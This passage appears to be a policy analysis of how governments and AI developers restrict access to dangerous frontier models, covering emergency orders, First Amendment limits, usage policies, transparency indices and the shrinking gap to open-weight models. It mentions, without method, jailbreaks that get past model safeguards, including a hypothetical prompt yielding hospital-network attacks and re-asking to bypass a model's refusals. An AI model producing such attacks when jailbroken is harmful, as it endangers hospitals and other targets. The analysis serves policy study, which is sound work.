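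An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had promoted openly since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### A serious weakness in a released model

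Suppose a developer sells a hosted model in Europe and the United States. On 1 March 2027, researchers show that a short prompt gets past its safeguards and makes it write working attacks on hospital networks. The developer needs three weeks to build a better classifier and wants to keep selling the model in the meantime.

In Europe, the Commission could test the model and then accept the developer's binding promise to fix it by 22 March. It could also request that the developer limit the model to vetted users until then. If the Commission asked for the developer's comments on the first day, the usual ten working days for a reply would run to the middle of the month, so the restriction might last only a week. In an urgent case the Commission could act sooner. It would not have to show that a particular number of people might die, but its request would protect only the European market.

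Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to judge that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and that the danger was imminent. Attacks on hospitals might well qualify. The Secretary could then serve a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April, and the order would expire by 15 April unless a final order replaced it.

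The developer would probably not need all that time. Once the classifier was ready on 22 March, the developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. If the fix met the order's conditions, the Secretary would have to lift the order. But if the Secretary was wrong about the danger from the start, the developer could lose several weeks of sales before a judge could review the evidence. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length would probably have ended before it reached a court.

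Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to prepare and file its case. The model would presumably stay on sale until the court ruled, perhaps until after the fix was ready. If someone used the weakness in those three weeks, the delay would be disastrous.

If the prompt only made the model point out known software flaws, as Anthropic said of Amazon's test of Fable, neither American proposal would allow an order. The Commission could still ask the developer to fix the weakness.

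### Constitutional limits on approval regimes

An American approval system would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are most suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks, which they call prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed state boards to require approval of films only under strict safeguards. The board must prove its case, it can hold back a film only briefly, and a court must decide promptly.

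Whether these rules apply to a model depends on whether releasing it counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for encryption code. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999 and called the licensing requirement a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A third court agreed in 2001 that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does.

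A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because people cannot read them. The model's answers look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers could argue that they choose the values a model expresses, and that users have a right to receive information.

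The government's best argument would be that it is regulating a dangerous function. It approves new drugs before sale, and courts do not treat that approval as censorship. The comparison fits fairly well if a rule covers only a model's ability to break into computers, but not if it lets officials reject a model for its political answers.

If the *Freedman* safeguards apply, the MONITOR Act would be the hardest to defend because every covered model would need permission. It would need short deadlines and quick access to a court. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it restricts only models that the Secretary considers dangerous, but its ban on early court review is a weakness. The July text exempts claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly exempt a developer that accepts the power and claims that a particular order violates its right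 to free speech. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting the *Freedman* safeguards because the government would first have to prove its case to a judge.

Laws that only require publication still raise a First Amendment problem, though a milder one, because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. SB 53 should be easier to defend, because it mostly requires companies to disclose technical facts about risk.

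The other main limit is on who may create an approval system. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. A general power to decide which AI models Americans may use would very likely need such authority. The 2018 export law that Lutnick used in June does not mention AI models, and lawyers dispute whether it covers using them remotely.

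Congress could settle that dispute by passing any of the four bills, although the First Amendment would still apply. The administration continues to make its own demands. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in the autumn, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If a developer refused, the White House would need to find a law that allowed it to enforce the requirement.

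## How private usage rules differ from public law

The bills before Congress set out who could block a model, on what grounds, and how a developer could object. Few of the restrictions that developers and officials imposed in 2025 and 2026 specified all three. In the table, "none" means that nobody has announced such a right or power.

| Case | Who decides | Source of authority | Criteria public? | Notice and reasons | Appeal | Enforcement | Speed of change |
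|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Anthropic | Contract | Mostly | None | None | Refusal of service | Immediate |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Contract | Partly | Decision, no reasons | None | Blocked requests, loss of access | Immediate |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Contract | Partly | None | None | No access | Immediate |
| OpenAI's Pentagon terms | Both parties | Contract | Partly | Private | Contract claim | Classifiers, termination | Days, if both agree |
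| Section 4713 exclusion | Secretary of War | Statute | Yes, but broad | Yes, sometimes afterwards | D.C. Circuit | Loss of Pentagon work | New statute |
| June export letter | Commerce Secretary | Statute, disputed | No | Private letter, few reasons | Very limited | Fines, prosecution | Immediate |
| GPT-5.6 request | White House and Commerce officials | None cited | No | Private talks | None | None formally | Immediate |
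| August review framework | NSA director, on coverage | Executive order | No | Participants only | None | None formally | Immediate |
| California's SB 53 | Developer writes the framework, state enforces it | Statute | Yes | Court case | Courts | Civil penalties | New statute |
| EU recall power | European Commission | Statute | Yes, but broad | Usually ten working days to reply | EU Court of Justice | Fines | New statute |

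Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules, apply them and handle complaints, so they can change the rules quickly. OpenAI rearranged its access tiers several times in 2026 as new models arrived. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. But a company can also change its conditions while an applicant is still trying to meet them, and a rejected applicant has no independent body to turn to.

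Under a statute, the people affected can usually read the rule, respond to a decision and challenge it in court. The June export letter was based on a statute, yet a customer who lost Fable got little more explanation than one whom Anthropic turned away. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export act from the general law on challenging federal agencies in court. A challenger therefore has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Section 4713 and the AI Act offer more protection because legislators wrote notice and court review into them.

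A firm that Anthropic excludes can look for another supplier, but a law can bind every supplier. A law can also protect people who have no contract with the parties. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a longstanding worry for American allies. Public decisions can also hurt outsiders. Rosen warns that the American designation could affect Britain's Ministry of Defence, which gets Claude mainly through Palantir, even though Britain had no part in the dispute.

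### Restrictions with state force but no legal form

The GPT-5.6 request and the August framework were neither private usage rules nor public law. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, so neither the company nor its customers had an order to challenge. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Trahan's complaint, "No law. No process. No oversight."

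Commerce's June list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 served much the same purpose as Anthropic's Glasswing list, but it had legal force. According to Tech Policy Press, the list was an annex to a letter. If Anthropic had let a foreign employee of an unlisted company use the model, it could have broken export law as well as its own policy.

American courts sometimes treat informal pressure as government action. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. To win, a challenger must show that the official used coercion, not just persuasion, and did so to punish or suppress speech. A software company that missed the GPT-5.6 preview would struggle to prove either, since officials called the process voluntary and the company had lost access to a tool,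 not a chance to speak.

### Legal limits on refusing a customer

Businesses in the United States and Europe may generally choose their customers. The law intervenes mainly when a company breaks a promise, abuses a dominant position or refuses someone for a forbidden reason.

Contract law protects only people who already have a contract. Suppose an engineering firm pays for a year of Claude, and a Chinese company buys 60% of the firm in the fourth month. Anthropic could probably close the account because its terms include the ownership rule. If Anthropic closed the account for a reason the terms did not allow, the firm could sue. American courts also expect a company to use its discretion under a contract in good faith. But they usually award money rather than order the supplier to restore access, and standard terms often cap the amount.

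Competition law matters mainly when the seller is dominant or acts together with its rivals. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a seller acting alone may choose its customers if it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a dominant ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival. The Court has since treated that case as close to the limit of liability. A start-up that Anthropic left out of Glasswing would have a weak claim, because OpenAI was selling a comparable model by May.

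European law is somewhat more favourable to the customer, but the supplier must still be dominant. Under *Bronner* (1998), the customer must also show that the product is indispensable and that the refusal would eliminate the customer as a competitor. The supplier can defend the refusal if it has an objective reason, such as a real risk of misuse.

An agreement between developers to refuse the same customers would be much riskier. American courts could treat it as a boycott, even if no single developer was dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, but each has a good defence if it decides separately what to do about a suspected copier.

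Under discrimination law, whether a company may refuse someone depends on the reason. A federal statute, section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and courts extend this to ancestry. Courts disagree about whether the statute also bars private companies from refusing people because they are foreign citizens. California's Unruh Act covers businesses of every kind and expressly forbids discrimination based on national origin, citizenship or immigration status.

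Anthropic's ownership rule probably complies with both statutes, because it depends on where a parent company has its headquarters. Anthropic would face more legal risk if its staff selected accounts to check because the users had Chinese names. Adopting its own rule against foreign nationals would be even riskier in California. Yet the June export letter required Anthropic to distinguish between Americans and many foreigners, and the Unruh Act makes an exception for distinctions by immigration status that federal law requires. The government can therefore order a restriction that a company could not safely adopt on its own.

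A 2018 European Union regulation generally bars companies that sell online services in the EU from refusing customers because of their nationality or country of residence within it. A developer could stay out of the EU market, but it could not easily serve Danes while refusing Greeks.

Consumer protection law controls what a company tells its customers more than whom it accepts. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer advertised expert access for all subscribers and then rejected most of them, the agency might object. It would have little basis to object if the developer had clearly warned subscribers that they could be rejected.

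European rules on unfair terms can also stop a company from reserving an unlimited right to cancel a consumer's contract. European data-protection law gives people a right to human review of some important, fully automated decisions. This right might help a researcher who fails an automated identity check, if losing access to a model counts as important enough. None of these laws gives a newcomer a general right to use a frontier model.

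### Research on usage policies

In the 2022 paper *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane proposed that developers host powerful models themselves and control how people use them. The main developers now largely work this way, and researchers have studied the rules attached to access.

Most usage policies forbid malware, fraud, child sexual abuse material and help with weapons, but they differ in how much else they forbid. *PRISM* (2024) counted the restrictions in each category of harm and found that developers of closed models set more restrictions on average in most categories. It suggests that developers of open models may write shorter policies because they rely on users to police themselves.

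Developers say much less about how they enforce their usage rules than about what the rules prohibit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. Every company published the uses it prohibited. Five of the indicators concern usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces its rules, how often it enforces them, and how the rules vary by region. Only Anthropic met all five, while OpenAI met three and Meta met two.

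A company can publish a usage policy without doing much to support it. DeepSeek met three of the five indicators on usage policies but none of the seven on monitoring after release.

OpenAI disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, when it pointed to a description of human reviewers, classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. For its 2025 model o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model could refuse to generate some images.

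In the index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave some users special access to a model and roughly how many users had it. The index predates Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic has since published approximate numbers for Glasswing, while OpenAI has mostly published targets.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers set a higher standard and 55 of the 100 indicators were new. But companies also became less cooperative. Only 30% of those the researchers approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

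The 2025 edition also dropped the earlier indicators on whether companies explain their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites figures from the previous edition, in which 8 of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly publish enforcement figures.

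*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* suggests that some policies may be mainly public relations, since a rule places no burden on a company that doesn't enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since cut off suspected copiers, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over two of its rules, so this criticism no longer fits them well. It remains reasonable for companies that publish rules but no evidence of enforcement.

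Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* used more than 150 publications to examine 13 organisations. It found that the leading ones had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made little. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside the companies knows how common most other misuse is. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether stricter access rules reduce misuse or mainly inconvenience honest users.

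### A developer's warning as the state's reason to act

A developer that withholds a model usually explains why it is dangerous, and officials can cite that explanation as a reason to intervene. White House adviser David Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was "some truth" in the warning, according to AsiaOne. After the June order, he used the same description to argue that Anthropic was responsible for fixing Fable's weakness, according to Coinlive.

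The words "cyber weapon" may be Sacks's paraphrase, but Amodei had called for state involvement. Two days before the order, he asked for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted a testing system that applied to developers generally, but Commerce restricted two models from one company.

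Sacks's argument leaves out a step, because Anthropic's warning about what Mythos could do without safeguards did not show that the jailbreak Amazon found had exposed those abilities in Fable. But an official who believes that a model is a weapon will act on less proof that a jailbreak has exposed its dangerous abilities, so the warning made the order easier to justify. The warning probably also strengthened the order's legal basis, since one of the powers Commerce used covers technology essential to national security.

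Developers have a reason to say less about their models. GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Mythos, but OpenAI described it less dramatically and received no order like the one for Mythos. The D.C. Circuit gave developers another reason when it used Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude's values as evidence against the company.

Concealing the danger would be worse, though. Glasswing's partners could prepare because Anthropic told them what Mythos could do. If Anthropic had released the model without telling them, they might have learned of its abilities from an attack. Others would probably have found out anyway, because outside testers also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far better at hacking than earlier models. A government that discovered such an ability by itself would have had much more reason to distrust the company.

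Developers can limit the problem by publishing specific results instead of comparing their models to weapons. Officials can use Anthropic's count of working exploits for an outdated version of Firefox to see what a model can do and under what conditions. Developers would also have less reason to stay quiet if they all had to publish results from the same tests, because being candid would no longer make a company look more dangerous than its competitors.

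### Gating when open-weight models follow

A list of approved users is less useful once anyone can download a similar model. To measure how soon that happens, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched leading open-weight models with closed ones that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

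The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker on the long attack, but a full run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for either Opus model. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

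Other measurements are broadly similar. CAISI, the US testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking, but well behind the strongest closed American models. In October the research group Epoch AI tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability (*Open-weight models*). For general ability, Epoch AI estimates an average gap of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

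If a gap of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026, but none of these tests shows that one did. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model that can do some of what Anthropic feared in April. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix can appear in the public source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, and that each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot prevent people from using GLM-5.3 this way.

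Restricting who can use a model can give defenders a useful lead over attackers. Suppose a closed model can find a certain flaw in March, and an open-weight model can find it in September. A software maker with access in March might publish a fix in May, which leaves its customers four months to install it. A maker that gets access in August has only a month for both steps. A very short list of approved users becomes harder to justify as the gap between closed and open-weight models shrinks, because many flaws will remain unfixed when attackers get an equivalent model.

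If closed models keep improving, each new one puts approved defenders ahead again of attackers who rely on open-weight models. But unapproved defenders stay behind too. ORF Middle East objects that a few hundred approved organisations cannot include everyone who will be attacked next. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

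That is a good argument for open-weight models, but it does not show that they help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web also quotes a sceptic who points out that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

Open-weight models also limit the power that a few companies and officials gain by restricting access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that such restrictions, whether company safeguards or export controls, concentrate control over AI. Excluded users can download an open-weight model instead, including those whom developers excluded for good reason.

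Public law also has trouble controlling open-weight models released abroad. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing weights or offering Chinese models to their customers, but it could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing its next model in China.
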